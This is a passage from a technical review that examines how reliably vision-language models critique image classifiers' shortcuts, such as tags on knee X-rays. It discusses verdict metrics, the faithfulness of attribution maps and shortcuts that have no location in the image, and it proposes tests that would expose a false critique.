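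Some real models behave like this critic. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One, LLaVA-Med-7B, said "yes" to every question it answered. On a subset where every finding was present, always answering "yes" scores 100%. A language model given only the text of the questions scored 91.8% on this subset, more than any of the multimodal systems that used the image. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, reveals the problem because any constant answer scores 50%.

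Koebler and colleagues probably measured recall. The supplement's wording is more exact and makes GPT-4o-mini's gain easier to understand. With a precision of 0.42, most of the rejected clusters would contain no letter. Some might cover only dark film, but others would cover the knee, and Ghitu and colleagues found that masks did the most harm when they spilled onto core features.

If the measure is recall, it conflicts with the knee Judge's instructions, which require it to accept a cluster that covers both the letter and a large part of the relevant features. Recall would count accepting that cluster as a mistake. GPT-5's score of 1.00 would then mean either that no such cluster occurred or that GPT-5 rejected them all.

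Even a critic that rejected far too much could raise worst-group accuracy, because random guessing would beat the original classifier's 0.03. But average accuracy stayed about the same when the classifier trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't reject the joint on a large scale. For GPT-5, Koebler and colleagues report only the worst-group gain.

A full report would give the numbers of shortcut clusters and other clusters that were rejected and accepted, with mixed clusters listed separately. It would state how much of the joint the masks cover and give separate error rates for the Critic and the Judge. It would also include results for the skin images, where the prompts instruct the models to reject nearly everything except the lesion. Confidence intervals would help too, because with 143 shortcut clusters, a score of 0.87 is uncertain by about five or six points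 in either direction, and a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%.

### What people thought of the critiques

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people to assess the method's output. The participants had a background in data science and were familiar with medical imaging. They answered 26 questions covering the knee and skin images, with three kinds of task:

- Given the original image and the clusters, they selected the irrelevant clusters. They agreed with the model's selection in 88% of cases.
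- Given the Critic's written reasoning as well, they judged whether it was correct. They agreed with it in 87% of cases.
- Given the classifier's attribution maps from before and after retraining, they found the later maps closer to their expectations in 86% of cases.

The cluster task is the best evidence of the three because participants had to make their own selection. Unlike recall, it can also show whether a critic rejects too much. Judging whether a coloured region covers a letter or a bandage doesn't require medical training.

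But the 88% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance. If a skin image had seven clusters and only one covered the lesion, a person and a model who each accepted one cluster at random and rejected the other six would still agree on about 76% of the clusters. Koebler and colleagues note that 88% is in line with the verdict accuracy of 87%, but this is weak confirmation, because the 87% measures success on clusters that contain a letter rather than agreement with people.

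The participants' agreement with the Critic's reasoning is weaker evidence, because a fluent argument can persuade the people who read it. They could check the argument against the image, but they couldn't reliably tell whether a patch of bone shows signs of arthritis, or whether the edge of a mole matters for the diagnosis. Only radiologists and dermatologists could do that, ideally by making their own judgement before reading the Critic's.

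People's preference for the later maps shows that retraining changed them in the intended direction, but not that the classifier had become reliable. The retrained knee classifier still misclassified most of the images in its worst group.

### Reading letters and recognising disease

The models in these experiments are old, and current ones are much better at vision. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading general models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5. The scores below are those most relevant to a critic. Metrics differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

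| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Range of the other five | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 (people) |
| Locating a described object | 93.1 | 77.4–87.7 | 96.2 (people) |
| Answering medical questions with images | 86.0 | 73.9–79.7 | 81.5 (earlier general model) |
| Locating findings on chest X-rays | 61.5 | 20.8–58.2 | 81.8 (specialist model) |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 (people) |

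All six models read text nearly as well as people do, or slightly better. A current critic should therefore have little trouble with a letter on a knee X-ray, which is consistent with GPT-5's perfect score. But models can answer questions about a medical image and still be poor at locating the finding. On the pathology images, Rasheed and colleagues found that models outlined cell nuclei accurately but struggled to tell one type from another.

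Bone X-rays show the same contrast. *MSK-LLaVA* introduces a specialised model that writes reports on them and compares it with other models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. The study uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On fractures, the specialised model scored 0.86 on the study's internal test images and 0.93 on external ones. The comparison models scored between 0.24 and 0.48 on the internal images and between 0.08 and 0.43 on the external ones. The internal set had 35 images with a fracture and 65 without, so a model that reported a fracture every time would have a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.52, which is higher than any comparison model's score.

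Yet one of them, MedGemma, had the best score of all on prosthetic hardware in the internal set, at 0.93. A metal implant stands out on an X-ray much as a letter does, while a fracture can be a thin line. (The models also had to mention the fracture in a written report, which may be harder than answering a direct question about it.)

This supports Koebler and colleagues' decision not to ask the Critic which part of the knee matters. Someone would have to test current models on narrowed joint spaces and bone spurs before using their verdicts to decide what a classifier should ignore.

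### Finding the marked region

A critic that recognises letters can still attach one to the wrong cluster. Models are much better at reading regions that are already marked than at finding them. *CrossProjection* (2026) tests spatial understanding across outside views and cut-through sections. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to redraw boxes marked on a single drawing, it got 98% of them right. When it had to find the regions itself, it got 54% to 58%, depending on the source of the drawings. Only one other model found a substantial share, and many of the leading models found almost none. LVLM-VA marks the regions in advance and supplies an overlay on the X-ray, so it mostly needs the model to read marked regions.

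The accuracy of a critique depends heavily on how the image is marked. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an attempt to have GPT-4o, the model LVLM-VA used, name the part of a picture that a heatmap highlighted. The heatmap highlighted the wooden background behind a ring, but GPT-4o kept naming the ring, even after the researchers explained how to read the heatmap and tried several prompts and layouts. They concluded that a heatmap alone couldn't direct the model's attention, and masked the picture instead. This is one example and not a measured error rate, but this mistake would matter most for a critic. If the classifier relies on something in the corner of an image, a critic that describes the most prominent object will report no problem.

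LVLM-VA uses a few solid colours, which may be easier to read than a heatmap. Still, *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) warns that benchmarks built on marked regions can be unreliable. Koebler and colleagues varied the number of clusters but report no test with different colours or overlay styles, so how much either affects their verdict accuracy is unknown.

### Does the critic look at the image?

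The knee prompt gives the letters and their usual position, so a model could write "the grey cluster covers a marker" about any cluster near the edge without detecting a letter. That statement would often be right, since more than half of the critiqued images contain a marker.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this sort of guessing by keeping each question the same but swapping the X-ray for another patient's. If the new patient has the opposite finding, a model that relies on the image should change its answer. Four systems did use the image, but after such a swap they still gave the same answer in about half of the cases they had originally got right. Another system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed its answers about equally often whether or not the new patient's finding was different. Given random noise instead of an X-ray, it still gave 87% of its originally correct answers. By contrast,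 when a photo of a cat replaced the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B refused most questions, replying that there was no chest.

Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while eight open systems scored between 50% and 73%. The strongest commercial models may do better.

The same test would be easy to run on LVLM-VA. The letters on the knee X-rays are artificial, so a version of every image without them should exist. Someone could give the Critic those versions with the same clusters and prompt. If the Critic still reported a letter in the grey cluster, it would be relying on the prompt and the cluster's position.

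### Shortcuts in the critic itself

Large models learn shortcuts too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected examples from ordinary photographs. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as deciding that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella.

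To confirm each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case only if one or more of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature present, which left 124 shortcuts.

All 15 models in the study scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the original photographs, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to the researchers choosing photographs that GPT-4o had got wrong, which especially affects GPT-4o's own score. The best model reached 51% on the generated images, which are a fairer test.

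The largest category, with 37% of the shortcuts, was visual predominance, where a model answers about the most striking thing in the picture instead of what it was asked about. GPT-4o's focus on the ring looks like the same error. Another 33% involved objects that often appear together, as when a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. A critic that makes this error might accept water as part of a waterbird and approve a shortcut it should reject.

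Models do better when warned that an image might contain misleading features. Yang and colleagues gave this warning and asked models to describe the features before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16% to 42%, compared with 25% when it was asked only to reason step by step. The prompts in LVLM-VA specify the shortcut, which probably helps even more.

Training on many examples of shortcuts worked even better. It raised one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35% to 78% on shortcuts it hadn't trained on, but its overall performance fell by 14%. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid many of these mistakes.

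### Catching unsupported critiques

A developer who can't check every critique by hand might want a warning when one describes something that isn't there. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, propose a visual fidelity score for this purpose. A language model turns an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, worded so that "yes" confirms the claim. A vision-language model then answers them, and

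$$\text{visual fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered "yes"}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

Suppose the Critic writes that the grey cluster covers a letter "R" in the bottom left corner and no bone. The questions might be whether there is an "R" in that corner, whether the grey cluster covers it, and whether the cluster is free of bone. If only the last answer is "no", the critique scores 2/3.

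A second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the other answers. In one example, a model classified a photo as taken at noon because of the lighting and a clock, but its explanation didn't mention the time on the clock. Another model estimated how strongly this explanation supported each possible answer. Noon got 0.98, afternoon, the right answer, got 0.72, and the other two got almost nothing. The score is noon's share of the total, or 0.57. For LVLM-VA, the possible answers would be "relevant" and "not relevant", and a score near 0.5 would identify critiques too vague for the Judge to use.

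He et al. tested the scores on three models and three sets of questions. Visual fidelity was on average 0.11 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the product of the two scores was 0.16 higher. These differences are large enough to help sort many explanations, but too small to determine whether a single answer is correct. Three experts checked 210 of the verification questions and found 95% of the answers correct.

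The scores also helped people who couldn't see the image decide whether to believe a model. On one set of questions, showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points and made them 15 points less likely to accept a wrong answer.

For a critic of classifiers, the biggest gap in visual fidelity is that it measures the accuracy of only what the explanation mentions. If the Critic overlooks the letter but correctly describes the dark film around it, the critique can score 1.00. Invented letters would lower the score, but missed letters, which reduce recall, would not. A critique can also describe a cluster accurately but draw the wrong conclusion about its relevance.

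*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) adds a score for omissions. A model lists the visual concepts relevant to the question, and the score is the share of them that the explanation mentions. If "letter" were on the list, a critique that left it out would score lower. But the list can be poor, as when a model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic and its explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for mentioning both animals.

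The same example had a visual fidelity of only 0.33, partly because nobody can confirm from a photo how two animals relate to each other. Critiques of X-rays could have the same problem, because a verifier that looks for worn cartilage, which X-rays don't show directly, might reject a sound statement.

Hossain and colleagues built their tool to let people inspect the evidence behind such scores. In a test, 16 AI researchers and practitioners each examined about six explanations in ten minutes. At that pace, checking the critiques of all 256 knee X-rays would take about seven hours, though looking for a letter is probably quicker. Checking a random sample of 50 would take about 80 minutes. If the reviewer recorded both accepted and rejected clusters, the sample would give a rough estimate of precision and recall.

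## Can a correct critique of the attribution map still misdescribe the classifier?

Suppose the Critic writes that a classifier relied on the joint in a knee X-ray and not on the letter. This is true only if the Critic read the attribution map correctly and the map is faithful, meaning it reflects what drives the classifier's output. Verdict accuracy measures only whether the Critic read the map correctly, so a Critic with perfect verdict accuracy will still repeat any errors in the map.

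An invented example shows how this can happen. A classifier adds up contributions from separate parts of the X-ray. One corner pixel is dark if there is no tag and grey or white if there is one. Attribution compares the image with reference images, and here half of them have a dark corner and half have a grey tag. The image to explain has a white tag. The numbers are contributions to the score for "healthy".

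| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0 | 0 |
| Grey tag | 2 | −2 |
| White tag | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the references | 1 | −1 |
| Attribution of the white tag | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Change in score after erasing the white tag | −1 | 0 |

On this image, classifier A uses the tag, but its attribution map shows nothing there. Classifier B's map highlights the tag, even though B would give the same score without it. A critic that described both maps perfectly would wrongly conclude that B relies on the tag and A does not. Both maps are computed correctly, but attribution compares the image with the references, while the expert wants to know how the score would change if the tag were removed from the same image.

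Another problem is that LVLM-VA doesn't show the Critic the clusters' scores. On a tagged film, some cluster covers the letter even if the classifier ignores it, so the Critic could correctly report this and the Judge could reject the cluster. This would barely affect retraining, because the penalty is close to zero for pixels that don't affect the output. But an expert who read the critique would wrongly believe that the classifier used the letter as a shortcut.

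### Maps from classifiers with and without a shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps on classifiers with deliberately planted shortcuts. Its motivating example is a ResNet-50 that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag, almost exactly the classifier that Koebler and colleagues later tried to repair. The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, and added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

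Without looking at any map, they determined which classifiers used the shortcut. They took images that a classifier had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured how often the answer changed to the class associated with that signal. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

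They then made maps for tagged images and used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, to compare them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Two random images score far below 0.1 on SSIM, and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity. These are the results for knees.

| Attribution method | Classifier that uses the tag | Normal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
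| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.76 | 0.63 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, produced maps that matched the tag about equally well whether or not the classifier used it. On the dog photos, the plain gradient maps matched the tag better for the normal classifier (SSIM 0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). SSIM compares whole images, so part of each score comes from areas far from the tag, and a person might notice a difference that barely changes the score.

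The researchers therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 when people saw no explanation and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, and warning them about possible shortcuts didn't change either number. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on concepts defined in advance.

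Adebayo and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT-SHAP, the attribution method LVLM-VA uses. They also found that maps can confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects, if the images contain it and the map explains the class associated with it. The knee experiment mostly meets these conditions, because its prompts name the letter and 56% of the critiqued images contain one. So Adebayo and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for anyone trying to discover a shortcut nobody suspects yet.

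*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes an exercise that trains a classifier to use a white corner square as a shortcut for recognising cars. The peak of a Grad-CAM map fell on the square in every image that had one, and on the same corner in 92% of images without it. The map is informative even when the square is missing, since the classifier does respond to what is in the corner, but a critic looking at such an image could only report that the highlighted corner is empty.

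Other results are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) introduces a method that attributes predictions to concepts, and tests it on classifiers trained with a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the images. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the attributions to real concepts shrank, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. An explanation can therefore track reliance on a shortcut across a series of classifiers, but a developer usually has only one classifier and so can't make this comparison.

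### A proof about additive attribution

The example with classifiers A and B is a simple case of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the right total, which is why Koebler and colleagues chose DeepLIFT-SHAP. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

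Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to decide whether small changes to that feature affect the output. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly deciding that they do, and specificity is the chance of correctly deciding that they don't, both for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin for each feature would, on average, flag half of the features that matter and rule out half of those that don't. If a rule flags 90% of the features that matter, the most we can guarantee is that it rules out 10% of those that don't, which is no better than flagging 90% of features at random.

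The proof assumes that some references lie outside the small range of changes being considered, and that the network can behave in any piecewise linear way outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution for the feature, some network has both, because its behaviour near the references can be adjusted to produce that attribution.

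This is a worst case, and training might never produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and checked whether a pixel's attribution indicated how much changing that pixel affected the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, as did the gradient and two other simple methods.

These results are weaker evidence against LVLM-VA than they first appear. The experiments tested single pixels, while a letter covers many, and the total over a region may be more reliable than any one pixel's score. Neither the proof nor the experiments directly address DeepLIFT-SHAP, which only approximates Shapley values. Still, the results show that completeness does not guarantee faithfulness.

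### Heatmaps on different networks

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that the faithfulness of a heatmap varied with the network it explained. The researchers trained four types of network to recognise defects on semiconductor wafers and scored the maps with a deletion test. The test blacks out pixels, starting with those the map marks as most important, and tracks the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a lower score is better.

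A vision transformer scored 0.211 with Attention Rollout, which uses the network's attention weights. The other three networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525 with Grad-CAM. All four scored about 0.1 with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. This suggests that the differences came mainly from the mapping methods.

However, the networks' ranking reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blacking them out. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that the results of such tests also depend on the size of the deleted pieces and on whether the score tracks the predicted class or the true one. A single deletion score therefore can't establish that a map is faithful to the classifier.

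*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) explains why deletion is unreliable. An image with holes may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond unpredictably. What counts as deletion is also unclear. On an X-ray, for example, a black patch looks like bare film, which could itself be evidence for one of the classes.

SURF is an alternative to deletion for evaluating explanations that list concepts and give each one an importance. For every class, it multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the network's score. Suppose an explanation of "school bus" lists wheels (strength 0.8, importance 2) and yellow (strength 0.5, importance 1). The total is 2.1, so if the network's score is 5, the list accounts for less than half of it.

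Kumar and Ahuja replaced the concepts with random ones, which should make any explanation less faithful. Of the measures they compared, only SURF passed this check. Many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful when measured with SURF. They didn't test LLEXICORP, but their result is a reason for caution about it, because GPT-4o can name a filter's pattern correctly even if the listed patterns explain little of the prediction.

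The location of internal activity can also mislead a critic. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compares where features in a vision transformer are active with the parts of the image that caused the activity. In a manual check of 100 features per layer, the two didn't match for about 14 features in layer 22, the worst layer. For those features, a critic that named what was in the active area would name the wrong thing. LVLM-VA avoids this mistake because DeepLIFT-SHAP traces the output back to the pixels.

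### Shortcuts without a location

Even a completely faithful map can lead to a false description. Suppose a classifier measures only the film's overall brightness, because one hospital's healthy patients happened to get brighter X-rays. It gives every pixel the same weight. The invented image below has two pixels of background film and two of bone, all 50% brighter than in the reference image.

| Pixel | Reference | Image | Difference | Share of attribution |
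|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Background 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Bone 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Bone 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 43% |

The bone correctly gets 86% of the attribution because it contributes most of the extra brightness. The Critic would correctly report that the important clusters cover the knee, even though the classifier relies on brightness and has not learned to recognise knees. Retraining would leave this shortcut in place.

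A heatmap shows location, so it can't identify cues that have no particular location, such as brightness, a colour cast, blur over the whole image, or the noise of a particular camera. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the related point that a heatmap can land on the right object and still be unfaithful. A map centred on the joint is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises arthritis.

Some of these shortcuts are also invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels, which often correlate with what a picture shows. For example, in a large collection of web images, football photos tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

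To find out whether networks use such traces, they recompressed the photos in ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied the share of images that followed this assignment and trained a ResNet50, the same type of network as the medical classifiers in LVLM-VA, on each version. The more closely the setting matched the class, the more the network's predictions depended on it. When the match was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link between setting and class. The network also became better at detecting traces that the researchers hadn't manipulated, such as the camera's make.

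Compression affects the whole picture, so there is no region for a critic to reject, and a vision-language model probably couldn't describe the trace it leaves even if that trace were highlighted. An expert's specification wouldn't help either, because nobody would think to mention JPEG settings. Combining random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale in the training images did help. It made the network much less sensitive to traces of both cameras and processing, and nobody had to identify a shortcut first.

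Attribution maps can fail to reveal a classifier's reliance on a cue even when the cue has a definite location. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the blur affected only the background, so an ideal map would have highlighted that region. None of the attribution methods they tested reliably revealed that a classifier relied on the blur. TCAV also performed poorly, even when they specified blur as the concept to test for.

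### What the image-corruption test measures

Koebler and colleagues accept that clusters may not isolate a global shortcut. Their reply is that it can still help to discourage the classifier from using irrelevant regions. Their evidence is the test with altered skin images, in which they compared how much accuracy the original and retrained classifiers lost:

$$\text{reduction in loss} = (\text{clean} - \text{altered})_{\text{original}} - (\text{clean} - \text{altered})_{\text{retrained}}$$

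The reduction was 0.025 for a change in gamma (which lightens or darkens the midtones), 0.022 for blur and 0.055 for contrast. For example, if altering the contrast had lowered the original classifier's score by 15 percentage points, it would have lowered the retrained one's by 9.5.

All three improvements were statistically significant across seven runs. They make sense, because if a classifier has learned to ignore the skin around a lesion, its output should change less when that skin gets darker or blurrier.

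However, the test doesn't involve a global shortcut. Nothing indicates that blur or contrast predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so there is no reason to think the original classifier learned to use them as evidence. It may simply have performed badly on unfamiliar images. The Critic didn't report blur or contrast as a problem either, since the researchers altered the images only after retraining. The result shows that the retrained classifier is somewhat more robust to corruption, but not that LVLM-VA can detect a classifier's reliance on blur.

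Testing whether the Critic can detect a classifier's reliance on blur would require training images in which about half of the benign lesions and almost none of the malignant ones were blurred. The researchers could then check whether the Critic mentioned blur and whether retraining improved accuracy on blurred malignant lesions. The results might well be disappointing, because the blur would cover the lesion too, and the Critic is instructed to accept the lesion as a valid region for the classifier to use.

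### When one shortcut replaces another

A critique that was correct when the Critic wrote it can also become false after retraining, if the classifier switches from the tag to another shortcut, such as slightly darker film on the tagged images. An expert who had read only the original critique might then think the problem was solved.

Kuhn and colleagues saw something similar when they applied their patch-deleting method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with labels for 40 attributes. They had expected the selected patches to capture gender, but the patches showed the colour of clothes, jewellery and neckties. The collection's labels confirmed that some of these features correlated with the class.

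Kuhn and colleagues present this replacement of one shortcut by another as a replication of the 2023 "Whac-A-Mole" study by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, which found that shortcuts often occur together and that suppressing one can strengthen the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also discovered the Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's photos of cartons. Kuhn and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the replacement on CelebA, and their classifier was already more than 90% accurate on its worst group. Their observation therefore shows that other shortcuts were available, but not how much they hurt accuracy.

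Suppressing one cue doesn't always make a network rely more on another. Stojnić and colleagues found that making networks less sensitive to JPEG compression also made them less sensitive to other traces, and they point out that this contradicts the earlier study. A likely reason is that compression, resizing and camera noise all leave similar fine-grained patterns, so a network that ignores one tends to ignore the rest. A necktie and a piece of jewellery have much less in common, as do a hospital tag and a dark film, so the knee classifier is probably closer to the CelebA case. The obvious precaution is to run the Critic again on the retrained classifier, which Koebler and colleagues don't report doing.

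### Tests that would expose a false critique

The most direct test is to add or remove the feature that the critique names and measure the change in the output, as SAIA does in its experiments. The knee test set nearly provides this test. The original classifier got 235 of 400 images right, including only 3 of the 100 arthritic knees with a tag. Even if it got all 200 healthy knees right, it must have recognised at least 32 of the 100 arthritic knees without a tag. If the two groups of arthritic knees are otherwise alike, adding a tag would change at least 29 of those 32 correct answers (91%) to "healthy". That is above the 85% that Adebayo and colleagues required, so critiques that attributed the errors to the letter were right about this classifier. However, this evidence comes from the accuracies and doesn't depend on the attribution map.

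Such tests need a control, because almost any edit disturbs the network a little. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) extracted the ten concepts that seemed most important for a class and set them to their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, whereas doing the same to random concepts gave 0.66. The accuracy of DINO, another vision model, fell from 0.76 to 0.62, compared with 0.73 for random concepts. The explanation therefore seems to have captured much more of what CLIP uses than of what DINO uses, which nobody could have learned from the concepts' names.

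Without a critique, someone could try changing pixels at random until the output moved. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how long this takes for a network whose output changes no faster than its input. To detect that some change of up to 5% in a pixel moves the output by 1%, with $n$ random tries, the sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five tries give 92%, but the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 tries. Blindly searching a whole X-ray is therefore impractical, whereas a critique that names the letter reduces the search to one edit. A critique can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone checks it.

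Before testing the classifier on new images, an expert should also work out what results the critique implies, and choose images for which a rival explanation implies different results. For the classifier that measured only brightness, edited images chosen this way would distinguish the two explanations.

| Edit | If it uses the joint | If it uses brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole film | Little change | Large change |
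| Swap in an arthritic joint of equal brightness | Large change | Little change |

Swapping the joint convincingly is hard, but brightening the film takes one line of code. In this case, brightening it would be enough to show that the critique is false.

These checks apply to one critique at a time. To find out how often a critic is wrong, researchers would have to test it on classifiers with known shortcuts and classifiers with none, without telling it which is which or naming any shortcut in the prompt. Some of the planted shortcuts should have no specific location in the image, such as brightness or compression. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses part of this idea. It ranks image regions by their importance to the suspect classifier and compares the ranking with that of a classifier trained on balanced data. A region important to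 both is less suspicious than one important only to the suspect classifier.

The normal classifiers matter as much as those with planted shortcuts. Koebler and colleagues tested their Critic only on classifiers that had a shortcut, so their results don't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a normal classifier. Ten normal classifiers would be too few, because even if the critic reported no shortcuts in them, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. With no false positives in thirty, the upper limit would be about 10%. The knee classifier needed only 1,000 training images, so training thirty more would be feasible.
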